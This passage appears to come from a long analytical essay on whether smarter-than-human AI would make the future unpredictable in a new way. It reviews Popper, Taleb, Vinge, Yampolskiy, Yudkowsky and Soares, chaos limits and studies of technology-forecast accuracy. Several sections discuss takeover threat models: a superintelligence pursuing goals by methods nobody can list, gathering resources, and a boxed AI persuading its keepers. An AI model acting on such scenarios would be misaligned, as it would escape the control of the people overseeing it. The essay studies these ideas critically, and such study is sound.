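A philosophical argument older than either essay gives a reason why people might have failed to foresee what printing or fossil fuels would do. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper tried to refute what he called historicism, the belief that scientific laws allow us to predict the course of history, as Marxists predicted the fall of capitalism. *Popper and the Course of History*, an article on the website Mises Wire, sets out his reasoning in three steps:

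1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational methods, how human knowledge will grow.
3. We therefore cannot predict the course of history.

The argument for the middle step is that anyone who could predict future knowledge would already have it, so it would not be future knowledge. The usual example is the wheel. Someone in the Stone Age who predicted its invention would have had to explain what a wheel was, and would have invented it by doing so. *Secular Stories Part 3*, an article in The North American Anglican, recounts that Taleb uses this example in *The Black Swan* and that the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre used it before him.

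The Mises Wire article objects that this is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people will know later but do not know now, then nobody has it now. Someone could still correctly predict what scientists will come to accept, and it would then no longer count as future knowledge. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will not know some of the answers in an exam, because it is impossible to know the answer to a question to which you do not know the answer. That is indeed impossible, but it does not show that the exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that the next century will bring discoveries nobody expects, but it treats this as a good guess based on past surprises, not as something logic can prove.

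In his preface, Popper argues for a stronger version, that no predictor, whether a human scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. This would apply to an advanced AI as much as to people, since the AI could not predict today what it will discover tomorrow. But the argument covers only self-prediction and leaves open whether an outsider could do better. A good teacher, for example, can often foresee what a student is about to work out. If AI systems made most discoveries, people would be the outsiders, and they might be less able to foresee those discoveries than a teacher is to foresee a student's.

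Even if we accept Popper's argument, it only rules out predicting future discoveries in detail. A Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that people would find easier ways to move heavy loads without knowing what those ways would be. According to Mises Wire, some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build a set. A forecaster can also predict the pace of discovery without naming any discoveries, as MacAskill and Moorhouse do when they estimate how soon a century's progress might fit into a decade.

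Broad social trends may be harder to foresee than broad technical ones. Weinberg suggests that futurists in 1950 foresaw something like video calls, more plastics and fabrics that are easier to clean, but still assumed that a housewife would do the cleaning in 2000. A reader objected that the magazine article Weinberg used as his example had predicted plastic dishes that would melt down the drain and living rooms that the housewife would wash with a hose. Weinberg conceded that he might have been too generous to the futurists.

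Forecasts of pace also lose much of their value when consequences have a fat tail, because the total effect then depends largely on what the few biggest inventions are. By Popper's argument, we cannot predict what those inventions will be. Taleb believes that the consequences of technology do have a fat tail. He writes that almost no important technology came from design and planning, and that the payoff of a venture is generally larger the less people expected it.

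Inventions are only one of four reasons MacIntyre gave for why societies are hard to predict. Another is that social life resembles a game, in which people act on their guesses about what others will do. Taleb argues that if the authorities had thought the September 11 attacks reasonably likely the day before, aircraft would have had locked, bulletproof cockpit doors and the attacks would have failed. Opponents who plan around our expectations are therefore an old source of surprise. People who hold the novelty view often stress that AI systems may be able to plan, but they need to explain why a planning machine would be harder to predict than a planning human.

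In *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), MacIntyre argued that social scientists are bound to fail in their search for scientific explanations, because what they study isn't predictable in the way such explanations require. That conclusion is too broad if Knight was right that manufacturers can predict the demand of many customers better than one customer can predict his own.

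### The forecasting paradox

Popper's argument depends on new knowledge. In *The Regress of Uncertainty and the Forecasting Paradox*, Taleb and Cirillo (2025) argue that forecasters should expect the future to be more extreme than the past even where nothing new has appeared, and they say this has direct implications for AI safety. Their argument starts with the margin of error in every estimate. That margin is itself an estimate, so it has its own margin of error, and so on without end.

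The simplest case is an analyst who says that some event has zero probability. Unless the analyst is infallible, this estimate could be wrong. A probability cannot be less than zero, so if the estimate is wrong, the true probability must be higher. The average over all the possible values is then above zero.

The same thing happens with the spread of a bell curve. Suppose an analyst thinks outcomes follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The true standard deviation may be 50 per cent higher or 50 per cent lower, with equal chances, so it is either 1.5 or 0.5. An honest forecast has to average the two curves. To see how prone the result is to extremes, we can calculate its kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations divided by the square of their average squared size. For a bell curve with standard deviation s, this is 3s⁴ divided by s⁴, so it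 is always 3. For the average of the two curves:

- The average squared deviation is (1.5² + 0.5²)/2 = 1.25.
- The average fourth power is 3 × (1.5⁴ + 0.5⁴)/2 ≈ 7.69.
- The kurtosis is 7.69/1.25² ≈ 4.9.

Errors in opposite directions do not cancel out, because the wide curve adds far more to the extremes than the narrow curve takes away.

The figure of 50 per cent is also an estimate. Taleb and Cirillo (2019), in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, represent each further layer of doubt by raising or lowering the standard deviation again. Three layers of 50 per cent give eight equally likely combinations, with standard deviations from 0.125 to 3.375. If ε is the error rate at each layer and n is the number of layers, then

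kurtosis = 3 × [(1 + 6ε² + ε⁴)/(1 + ε²)²]ⁿ

(The paper subtracts 3 from this, so that a bell curve scores zero.) With an error rate of 50 per cent, the expression in square brackets is 1.64, so every layer multiplies the kurtosis by 1.64. The chances of large results, calculated from the same model, rise much more steeply:

| Layers of doubt | Kurtosis | Chance of a result above 3 | Chance of a result above 6 |
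|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 | 4.9 | 1 in 88 | 1 in 63,000 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 13.2 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 210 |

One layer of doubt makes a result above 6 about 16,000 times more likely. A bell curve with the same overall spread would make it only about 40 times more likely, so most of the increase comes from the change in shape rather than the larger spread. The third layer barely affects results above 3 but makes results above 6 about five times more likely, because doubt matters most for the least likely events.

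Small doubts have the same pattern. With 25 layers of only 1 per cent each, a result above 3 becomes about 9 per cent likelier, while a result above 10 becomes more than 3,000 times likelier. (These figures are from Taleb and Cirillo's paper, which prints them under the wrong error rate.)

How bad this gets depends on whether the doubts shrink from one layer to the next. If the error rate stays the same at every layer, however small it is, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) grows without limit. If each doubt is 10 per cent smaller than the one before, starting at 20 per cent, Taleb and Cirillo's figures imply a kurtosis that settles at about 6.5, which is more than twice that of a bell curve but still manageable. Taleb (2012), in *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past*, does not object to stopping the regress at some layer, provided the analyst openly states that this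 is an assumption.

This gives a fairly exact way to state one disagreement about AI. Taleb and Cirillo allow forecasters to stop early where a long track record has tested both their estimates and their margins of error. Insurers have such a record for house fires, but nobody has one for systems more capable than people. A proponent of the novelty view could say that doubts about AI do not shrink, and a proponent of the amplification view could reply that this was equally true of early nuclear power, and that the layers of doubt were merely thicker at first. The mathematics is the same for both, and for rivers and share prices, so it cannot show that AI is a new kind of case.

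It also describes forecasts more than events. The 2025 paper's statement that "the future is structurally more extreme than the past" need not mean that worse things will happen. In the 2012 paper, Taleb says he does not believe that rare events are more probable than others think. He believes that uncertainty raises the expected payoff of betting on them. Similarly, engineers who doubt their estimate of a river's floods have good reason to build a higher levee, even though their doubt does not make the floods any larger.

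Kurtosis, a standard measure of extremes, can also fall while extreme results become more likely. This can happen when people disagree about the centre of the curve and not just its spread, as when some expect AI to be wonderful and others expect it to be terrible. Suppose everyone agrees that the standard deviation is 1, but the centre is equally likely to be +2 or −2. The kurtosis is then about 1.7, well below that of a bell curve, yet the chance of a result above 6 is 1 in 63,000, the same as with one layer of 50 per cent doubt about the spread. Taleb noted in 2012 that doubt about the centre can lower the kurtosis in this way.

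### What historical analogies leave out

The historian Adam Tooze distrusts the kind of comparison Cowen relies on. In *Against historic normalization*, an October issue of his newsletter Chartbook, Tooze (2026) argues that people facing uncertainty turn to history and find a story with an unstated happy ending. For example, people who warn of a new fascism are thinking of a movement that lost, and those who compare AI to the nuclear arms race are thinking of a race that governments managed. The latter also talk more about the Manhattan Project than about Hiroshima. Tooze thinks such stories make people underestimate how dangerous and, above all, how historically new their situation is.

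Cowen's essay fits this description in part. He says that anyone replaying history would accept the printing press "in a heartbeat", and that it was right to go ahead with fire. But he judges both knowing how they turned out, and if a technology had ended civilisation, nobody would be left to include it in the comparison. The comparison therefore gives little support to his expectation that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. His claim that nobody foresaw the consequences does not depend on the outcomes being good, so Tooze's objection does not undermine it.

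Tooze's own example of novelty differs from the novelty view because it doesn't depend on AI systems being able to think. He argues that the AI race differs from the Manhattan Project in its political economy, which relies on enormous private fortunes, junk bonds and elaborate financial engineering. He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. This difference is a good reason to distrust that particular analogy, and it may make AI harder to slow down. But speculative finance is an old source of surprises, and Tooze allows that the present may be a new mixture of familiar elements.

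A more direct objection to this reference class is that nothing on Cowen's list can make further inventions, as an AI system that did research would. People had to find uses for printing and fossil fuels, and their pace limited how fast the surprises arrived.

Advanced AI has partial precedents. The printing press sped up discovery by spreading what people already knew, and corporations and governments, which are Hanson's examples, are human creations that can solve problems no individual could. Every new generation consists of new minds whose values their parents did not choose, and Hanson's three premises rest on this comparison. In all these cases, though, the thinking took place in human brains, whose abilities forecasters knew from their own experience. The historical argument can establish that the future was very unpredictable before AI, but that does not rule out AI adding a new kind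 of unpredictability.

The argument narrows down where AI could add uncertainty. If nobody could foresee the effects of a major technology fifty years ahead, AI cannot make forecasts at that distance much worse. But Cowen accepts that people can foresee the short term, if imperfectly. If machines that can invent make the future harder to predict, forecasts of the next few months or years should therefore get worse, and people can check those forecasts.

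## The argument that smarter-than-human AI blocks prediction in a new way

Cowen compares AI with printing and fire. In slides for a talk, Vinge (2005) considered both, along with agriculture, and suggested that the closest comparison was the rise of humans within the animal kingdom. He wrote that what lies beyond such a change is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before".

Vinge (1993) first set out the argument at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection works, because they can test a change only by living with it. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines able to run such experiments even faster would make the future as different from the human past as humans are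 from other animals. These machines would also design more intelligent machines, with each generation taking less time than the last. He called the arrival of such minds the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge thought science fiction writers had noticed the problem first, because they try to write specific stories about what technology may do. They had once set unimaginable developments millions of years ahead, but he said their most careful extrapolations now ran into "an opaque wall across the future" much sooner. This is weak evidence, since a novelist may fail to imagine something that an economist or a physicist could partly predict.

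Vinge took the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics, where it can mean a point where a smooth, simple model fails. He did not mean that anything becomes infinite. The mathematician John von Neumann had already used the word for the accelerating progress of technology. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, which without superhuman minds would produce only a glut of riches that society never properly absorbed.

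Vinge also divided superhuman minds into two kinds. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours running much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week. "Strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind, and Vinge doubted that speed alone could produce one, since a dog's mind running for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight. The amplification view can fairly easily treat weak superhumanity as a very large speed-up, but the novelty view depends on something closer to strong superhumanity.

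### The 1998 symposium

Hanson invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea, and 13 did. He published their comments with Vinge's replies as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998). Vinge noticed that most people he talked to doubted that machines could ever equal human minds, whereas these critics mostly doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that people used "singularity" for three separate claims: that progress will become extremely fast, that superintelligence will appear, and that nobody can predict what follows. He thought the first two could be true and the third false. The third claim is very strong because it rules out any knowledge of what follows, and anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well.

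Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing superintelligences, forecasters could use economic theory to predict some of their behaviour. He also suggested that forecasters could list the values the builders of the first superintelligence were likely to have, and work out what kind of world each set would produce. He admitted that the details might be hard to calculate, and that we might be unable to imagine living in such a world. The larger difficulty is that this method works only if the system ends up with the values its builders intended. Bostrom recognised that it might not, but thought this would require a serious mistake.

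Hanson disputed Vinge's frequent analogy that superhumans would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People have general language and several sciences of the mind, so he thought they should be able to understand the general nature of a more capable mind. He saw "a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than a sharp horizon, though he accepted that new kinds of mind might thicken the fog somewhat.

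In his reply, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He reduced his position to saying that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for some years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this the mild form of his claim and still thought it very credible. His intuition favoured the strong form, in which superhumans are unknowable, but he increasingly found a view like Hanson's plausible. In that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person but draw on an enormous unconscious organisation beneath it, so the being would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

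Vinge's view had changed little by 2008. In an interview that year, which Orban published as *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said he was probably more strongly on the side of "not being able to see beyond" the event than most people, and he repeated the goldfish comparison.

The mild form depends heavily on the word "qualitatively", since Hanson could agree that progress would become harder to understand. Vinge (1998) explained what he meant in *Singularity*, a message to the email discussion that followed the symposium. He wrote that the human mind had been flexible enough to cope with past technological horizons, but that this change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. This states the novelty view clearly, but it is still an analogy, and Hanson's point about abstract thought probably applies to chimpanzees as well.

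Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI researcher and one of the symposium's commentators, later distinguished the core claim that smarter minds will make the future different in kind from the strong claim that the future is then absolutely unpredictable. The argument for the strong claim is that to know what a superhuman intelligence would do, we would have to be at least as intelligent as it is. Unlike the goldfish analogy, this argument has steps we can check.

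### A proof and its limits

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned it into a proof by contradiction. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

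Unlike Popper's argument about self-prediction, this proof is about outsiders, provided they are less intelligent than the mind they are trying to predict.

The proof rules out only complete prediction. A person who correctly predicted 95 of a system's 100 decisions could still be much less intelligent than the system, if the other five were the ones that mattered. A chess beginner can predict a champion's move when there is only one legal way out of check. Yampolskiy accepts this, and writes that statistical predictions can do better than chance and that the limit is most pronounced for generally intelligent systems in unfamiliar domains.

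There is also a gap between the second step and the third, because people can predict decisions without reasoning them out. Someone with an exact copy of a chess program can give the copy the same position and see what it plays. If the program makes no random choices, this predicts every move without making the person any better at chess. The person and the copy together are as good as the program, but AI developers also have copies of their systems. Often they still can't predict what a system will do, because they can't test the copy in a situation they haven't thought of.

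The proof applies to people as well as machines, since it works just as well if we replace "superintelligence" with "world chess champion" and "person" with "weaker player". People have always lived among specialists whose decisions they could not predict. Other specialists could usually follow those decisions, but no human could do the same with a superintelligence's.

Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem in support of this argument. The theorem says that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given non-trivial way. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs. The theorem also applies to programs with no intelligence, so it does not show that AI is unpredictable in a new way.

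Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be 100 per cent safe, but this does not follow just from our inability to predict its exact actions. We cannot predict a strong chess program's next move, but we can guarantee that it will be legal by having the software that runs the match reject illegal moves. This works because we know all the rules of chess. Yampolskiy's proof does not address whether anyone can write an equally complete set of rules for a system acting in the world.

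### Predicting the winner without the moves

Chess also shows that predicting actions and predicting outcomes are different skills. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make this point in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They cannot predict the moves of Stockfish, a program that plays far better than any human, but they can easily predict that it would beat them. They think that as AI systems in the real world get smarter, it will likewise become harder to predict exactly what they will do and easier to predict that they will achieve their goals.

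A weaker player can predict that Stockfish will win without knowing what moves it will make, because the prediction depends on Stockfish's record. Although the moves determine the result, a player who tried to predict the winner by guessing each of Stockfish's moves would be relying on a poor understanding of the game. Each move that surprises the player reveals something about chess that Stockfish's analysis included and the player had missed.

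The rating system used in chess puts numbers on this. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives Stockfish's rating as 3700 and the human record as 2882, a gap of 818 points.

| Rating advantage | Expected score of the stronger player |
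|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 818 | 99% |

The winner of a decisive game is hardest to predict when the players are equally skilled. As the gap in skill grows, the weaker player understands the stronger player's moves less, but the result becomes nearly certain. Even a handicap may not change the result. In November 2020 Komodo, a weaker chess program than Stockfish, beat the leading grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura despite a two-pawn handicap. Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence, but this can only be true of the moves, not the result.

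We can predict that a strong chess program will probably win because we know its goal is to win. LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis* makes the general point that if we can predict a superintelligence's goals, we can predict that it will probably achieve them, even if we don't know how. If we don't know its goals, greater ability can make the outcome harder to predict.

Suppose an AI system has some chance of achieving its goal, and that otherwise the world stays as it is. A forecaster has to name one outcome in advance. If the system has a single known goal, the forecaster predicts either that it will achieve that goal or that the world will stay as it is, whichever is more likely. If the system is equally likely to have any of ten goals, each leading to a different world, the forecaster can still name only one outcome.

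| System's chance of getting its way | Forecaster is right: one known goal | Forecaster is right: two possible goals | Forecaster is right: ten possible goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 45% | 10% |
| 99% | 99% | about 50% | 10% |

An AI system's goals hardly matter for prediction when the system is weak, because the best prediction is that nothing will change, but they matter more than anything else when it is very strong. If a system almost always achieves its goals, the future is highly predictable to people who know those goals and highly unpredictable to everyone else.

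Systems built only to predict are easier to anticipate. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine training an AI to predict the next picture from a webcam pointed at the sky. Almost any method that works will predict blue, grey or black, and none will predict plaid. The sky determines the right answer, so we know roughly what a good system will produce. A system that steers the world has no such answer to converge on, so two equally capable systems could steer the world in different directions.

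The best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares starts with the fact that chess has a known goal, one opponent, fixed rules and a clear meaning of winning, none of which is guaranteed elsewhere. There might be several powerful AI systems with conflicting goals, and a contest between equals is hard to predict. A system might want nothing that requires defeating anyone, or it might get most of what it wants while people keep most of what they have. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* observes that the core argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book begins from our inability to predict what AI systems will do once they are much more powerful than they were in training, but denies that this inability justifies more than 98 per cent confidence in disaster. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book lacks the evidence its title would lead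 a reader to expect.

Defenders of the book can answer that they do not need to know a system's goal if nearly every goal would lead it to take the same steps. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. A system can use energy and materials for almost any purpose, so we might predict that it will gather them even if we do not know what it will use them for. In an example Yampolskiy quotes, people who find a well-designed alien machine could recognise that its superconducting cables carry power without knowing what the power is for.

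This is a serious answer, because it would mean that the ten possible goals in the table had similar consequences for people. But it has to be true of almost all the goals a system might plausibly have. If the system has a chance p of achieving its goal, and a share q of its plausible goals would be disastrous for people, then the chance of disaster by this route is p × q. For that chance to be 98 per cent, p and q must each be at least 98 per cent. Chess gives some reason to expect a high p for a sufficiently capable system, but it provides no information about q.

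### What no mind can predict

Some things would remain unpredictable even to a superintelligence. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that nothing would be uncertain to a vast enough intelligence that knew every force and the position of every object. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, reply that every measurement has some error and that in chaotic systems these errors grow exponentially. Weather simulations are useful for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate.

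Pinball shows how little better measurement helps. According to *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. If the initial error is a fraction ε of the size at which prediction becomes useless, the number of collisions a player can predict is

n = ln(1/ε)/ln 5

With a measurement error of one part in a thousand, the prediction holds for about four collisions. Making the measurement a million times more precise adds fewer than nine, for a total of about thirteen. Quantum physics also limits how precise any measurement can be, so no amount of intelligence would extend the prediction indefinitely. Heninger and Johnson guess that something similar explains why weather forecasts have improved at a steady rate while the computing power behind them grew exponentially.

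Some of our uncertainty about the future therefore existed before AI and will remain however intelligent AI becomes. The limit also affects how much AI could surprise us. Heninger and Johnson note that a superintelligence would have little advantage over people at tasks that are very easy, such as noughts and crosses, or too hard for anyone, such as forecasting the weather on a particular day next year. We can be fairly confident that it would draw at noughts and crosses and fail to forecast the weather. Any new unpredictability has to come from tasks in between, where there is much room to improve on human performance.

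Human behaviour may also be partly unpredictable. Single neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically, although nobody knows how far this affects the brain as a whole. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to stories in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, setting off a long chain of events the AI had planned. If people are chaotic in the relevant ways, no AI could plan such a chain. An AI could still persuade people by ordinary means, which do not require it to predict every word.

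*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that the argument from chaos would also seem to show that humans cannot plan, though they plainly can. Anyone arguing that a superintelligence could do little better than people would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularity there is. The statistics of a chaotic system are also often predictable even though its exact path is not.

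A capable planner can also control a chaotic system instead of predicting it. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, can swing chaotically, but fast enough vibration will hold it upright. People who know that somebody is holding it upright can predict where it will be tomorrow, which they could not do when it swung freely. If AI systems brought more of the world under control, forecasters would need to know less about weather or crowds and more about the systems' goals.

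### Methods that nobody can list

The strong form of Vinge's claim, that nobody can predict anything once superhuman minds exist, seems to be wrong. But the milder form is stronger than chess makes it look. A chess player usually has a few dozen legal moves, which even a beginner can list. Stockfish may choose a surprising move, but it always chooses from that list. Nobody has such a list for business, war or science, so a more capable system could succeed by a method that no forecaster had considered. Kay and King describe the same problem of incomplete lists, but here an intelligent agent is also searching for the missing options.

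The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the safety organisation where Yudkowsky works, calls this "cognitive uncontainability". In its strong form, which Yampolskiy quotes, a system wins by using options that we did not imagine, could not invent and would not understand even if we glimpsed them in advance. How likely this is depends on how well we understand the field. We understand chemistry well enough to be confident that no intelligence will turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. We know much less about human psychology, and new ways of exploiting it have often surprised people.

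The institute's supporters add that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth could do. This example also supports the amplification view, because both groups were human and a thousand years of extra knowledge was enough to put the later group's abilities beyond the earlier group's foresight. If AI made centuries' worth of discoveries in a few years, people could face methods they had never imagined, even if no new kind of mind was involved.

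There is a further difference only if people could not learn what the system knows. A tenth-century scholar could probably have learned to understand radio after some years of teaching. Hanson expects that people could likewise learn the concepts a superintelligence uses, while Vinge's intuition was that they could not. Neither offers much evidence. The disagreement has limited bearing on forecasting, because an explanation given after an event does not help anyone predict it.

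A different objection is that AI will not be an actor at all. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and rejects treating it as something like a separate species. If that is right, the goals will remain human, which removes much of the uncertainty about outcomes but not the uncertainty about methods. The developers of Deep Blue, the program that defeated the world chess champion in 1997, had complete control over it and still did not know what moves it would play. A company that gives an AI system a goal and lets it choose the steps is in a similar position, except that no rulebook limits those steps.

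The remaining case for novelty is therefore about methods. AI may be the first thing people have built that searches for its own methods of reaching a goal across many fields, including methods nobody could have listed. Human rivals have always found such methods to use against one another, as the September 11 hijackers did. Supporters of the novelty view have to show that AI will find them more often, or in fields where people had good reason to think their list was complete. That requires knowing how often earlier inventions and disasters took a course nobody had listed.

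## How well past technologies and disasters were foreseen

Nobody has directly measured how well past technologies and disasters were foreseen. Researchers who check old forecasts count the predictions that came true and those that failed, so they miss inventions that nobody predicted. Their reviews are still the best record of how foreseeable technology was before advanced AI, although the results depend heavily on how the researchers scored the predictions.

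Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, analysed about 300 forecasts. They counted a forecast as a success if the event came early or late by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast's length, which is three years for a ten-year forecast. About 38 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 per cent of longer ones. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would happen.

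The grant-maker Open Philanthropy then commissioned a follow-up, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). Mullins collected 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and could verify 435 of them. The success rate was 34 per cent at ten years, 33 per cent at 11 to 20 years and 36 per cent beyond 20, so Mullins did not find the steep decline that Fye and colleagues had found. It is unclear why. One possible reason is that Mullins included population, which changes slowly, as well as economics and technology. Similar success rates also do not mean similar precision, because a 30-year forecast could miss by nine years and still count as a success.

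Two other reviews looked only at long-range forecasts. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they called "very likely" by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) had a panel rate them. The panel judged fewer than half to be good and timely, which suggests that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 predictions for 2020 from five sources, including an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the predictions from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Kott and Perconti's *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025) repeats this figure to argue that NATO can use such forecasts to plan its research.

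| Review | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Event close to the predicted year | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 | Event close to the predicted year, or within the predicted range | 33–36% at every distance |
| Albright | 100 | Panel's judgement that the forecast was good and timely | Under 50% at 33 years |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | Technology existed anywhere by 2020 | 76% at 20 to 30 years |

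Much of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent probably comes from the different scoring rules in the third column. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct even if the technology arrived fifteen years early or existed only as a tested prototype in a single country. Fye and colleagues would have marked many such forecasts wrong for being early.

### How selection and wording affect the scores

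Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reviewed these studies, including the one Open Philanthropy had paid for, and found it hard to learn much from any of them, partly because of vague wording. One forecast from 1964 was that "a central data storage facility with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. If "wide access" means thousands of people, the early internet qualifies, but if it means billions, the forecast was decades too early. Mullins found another 1964 forecast that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984. The bazooka dated from 1942, so the checkers assumed they had misunderstood the forecast.

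Reviewers deal with vague forecasts by dropping the worst cases and interpreting the rest, and both steps can change the score. Kott and Perconti discarded statements that were too vague to assess. They also turned conditional ones, such as "it is possible, if research succeeds", into flat predictions, so their experts were partly grading paraphrases. Mullins could not verify about 43 per cent of the forecasts that seemed clear enough to check. If the forecasts that could be verified were mostly about things governments already measured, the sample overrepresents the more stable parts of life.

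Forecasters also choose what to predict, so someone who wants a high score can make easy predictions, such as that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years' time. A fair test would compare each forecast with what a simple method would have predicted, but the old documents rarely allow this. Mullins estimated that random guessing would succeed 21 per cent of the time and concluded that every forecasting method did better. But forecasts that came from asking experts succeeded only 17 per cent of the time, and the statistical test showed only that this was not significantly worse than guessing. The 21 per cent figure also assumes that the predicted event happens within 59 years, and Open Philanthropy does not find the figure convincing.

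The most serious gap, which Kott and Perconti acknowledge, is that they did not count technologies that nobody had predicted, although they consider such a miss as serious as a false prediction. Under their method, a forecaster who correctly predicted ten inventions would score 100 per cent even after missing an eleventh that had major effects.

Three of the four reviews found that computing was easier to predict than most other technologies. Albright found that about 80 per cent of the 1967 forecasts about computers and communication were correct. Kott and Perconti's average was 0.87 for sensors, communications and other information technology, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Fye and colleagues also found computing unusually predictable, while Mullins did not separate it from other technology. Albright's explanation is that computers were already becoming cheaper and better at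 a steady rate in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

### Costs that fall along a trend

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how far such trends can be trusted. They started with yearly costs for 66 technologies, mostly chemicals but also transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, beer and milk. They kept the 53 that were clearly getting cheaper. Their model is a random walk with drift:

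y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change in y, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a factory fire raises a product's cost this year, the forecast for every later year starts from that higher cost.

They then pretended to stand at each point in the past, estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts. In the simplest version of the model, the average squared error τ years ahead is proportional to

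τ + τ²/m

where m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from shocks that accumulate, and the second from having estimated the slope wrongly, an error that grows every year. With five changes, the typical error at ten years is 5 times the error at one year, and at twenty years it is 9 times. With 33 changes, as for solar panels, the multiples are 3.6 and 5.6. The real errors grew in about this way, but they were larger, because a year of fast progress tends to follow another. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of fat tails in them.

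A predictable trend can still leave a wide range of outcomes. Solar panels cost $256 per watt in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and 82 cents in 2013. Farmer and Lafond expected the price to keep falling by about 10 per cent a year, and put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5 per cent. Their parameters imply a central forecast of about 15 cents per watt for 2030, with a 95 per cent range from about 2 cents to nearly $1.20.

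One of their findings bears directly on distinguishing the amplification view from the novelty view. Technologies that improved faster were also more erratic, and the noise, K, grew roughly as the rate of improvement to the power of 0.72. If a fast technology were simply a slow one sped up, the power would be 0.5. Fitting ten years of change into one would multiply the average change by ten but the noise by only √10, or about 3.2, because random shocks partly cancel. At a power of 0.72, a technology that improves ten times as fast has 5.2 times the noise. Over the same amount of progress, its forecast errors would be about 1.7 times as large as the slower technology's.

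So even without advanced AI, faster technologies seem to have been harder to predict than their speed alone explains. This comes from comparing different products, such as DNA sequencing and milk, so a single technology that accelerated might behave differently. But if forecasts about AI are somewhat worse than the speed-up explains, that alone would be poor evidence for the novelty view, since the older data have the same pattern.

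The sample makes the method look better than it is, because Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. They dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had been rising.

### Jumps ahead of the trend

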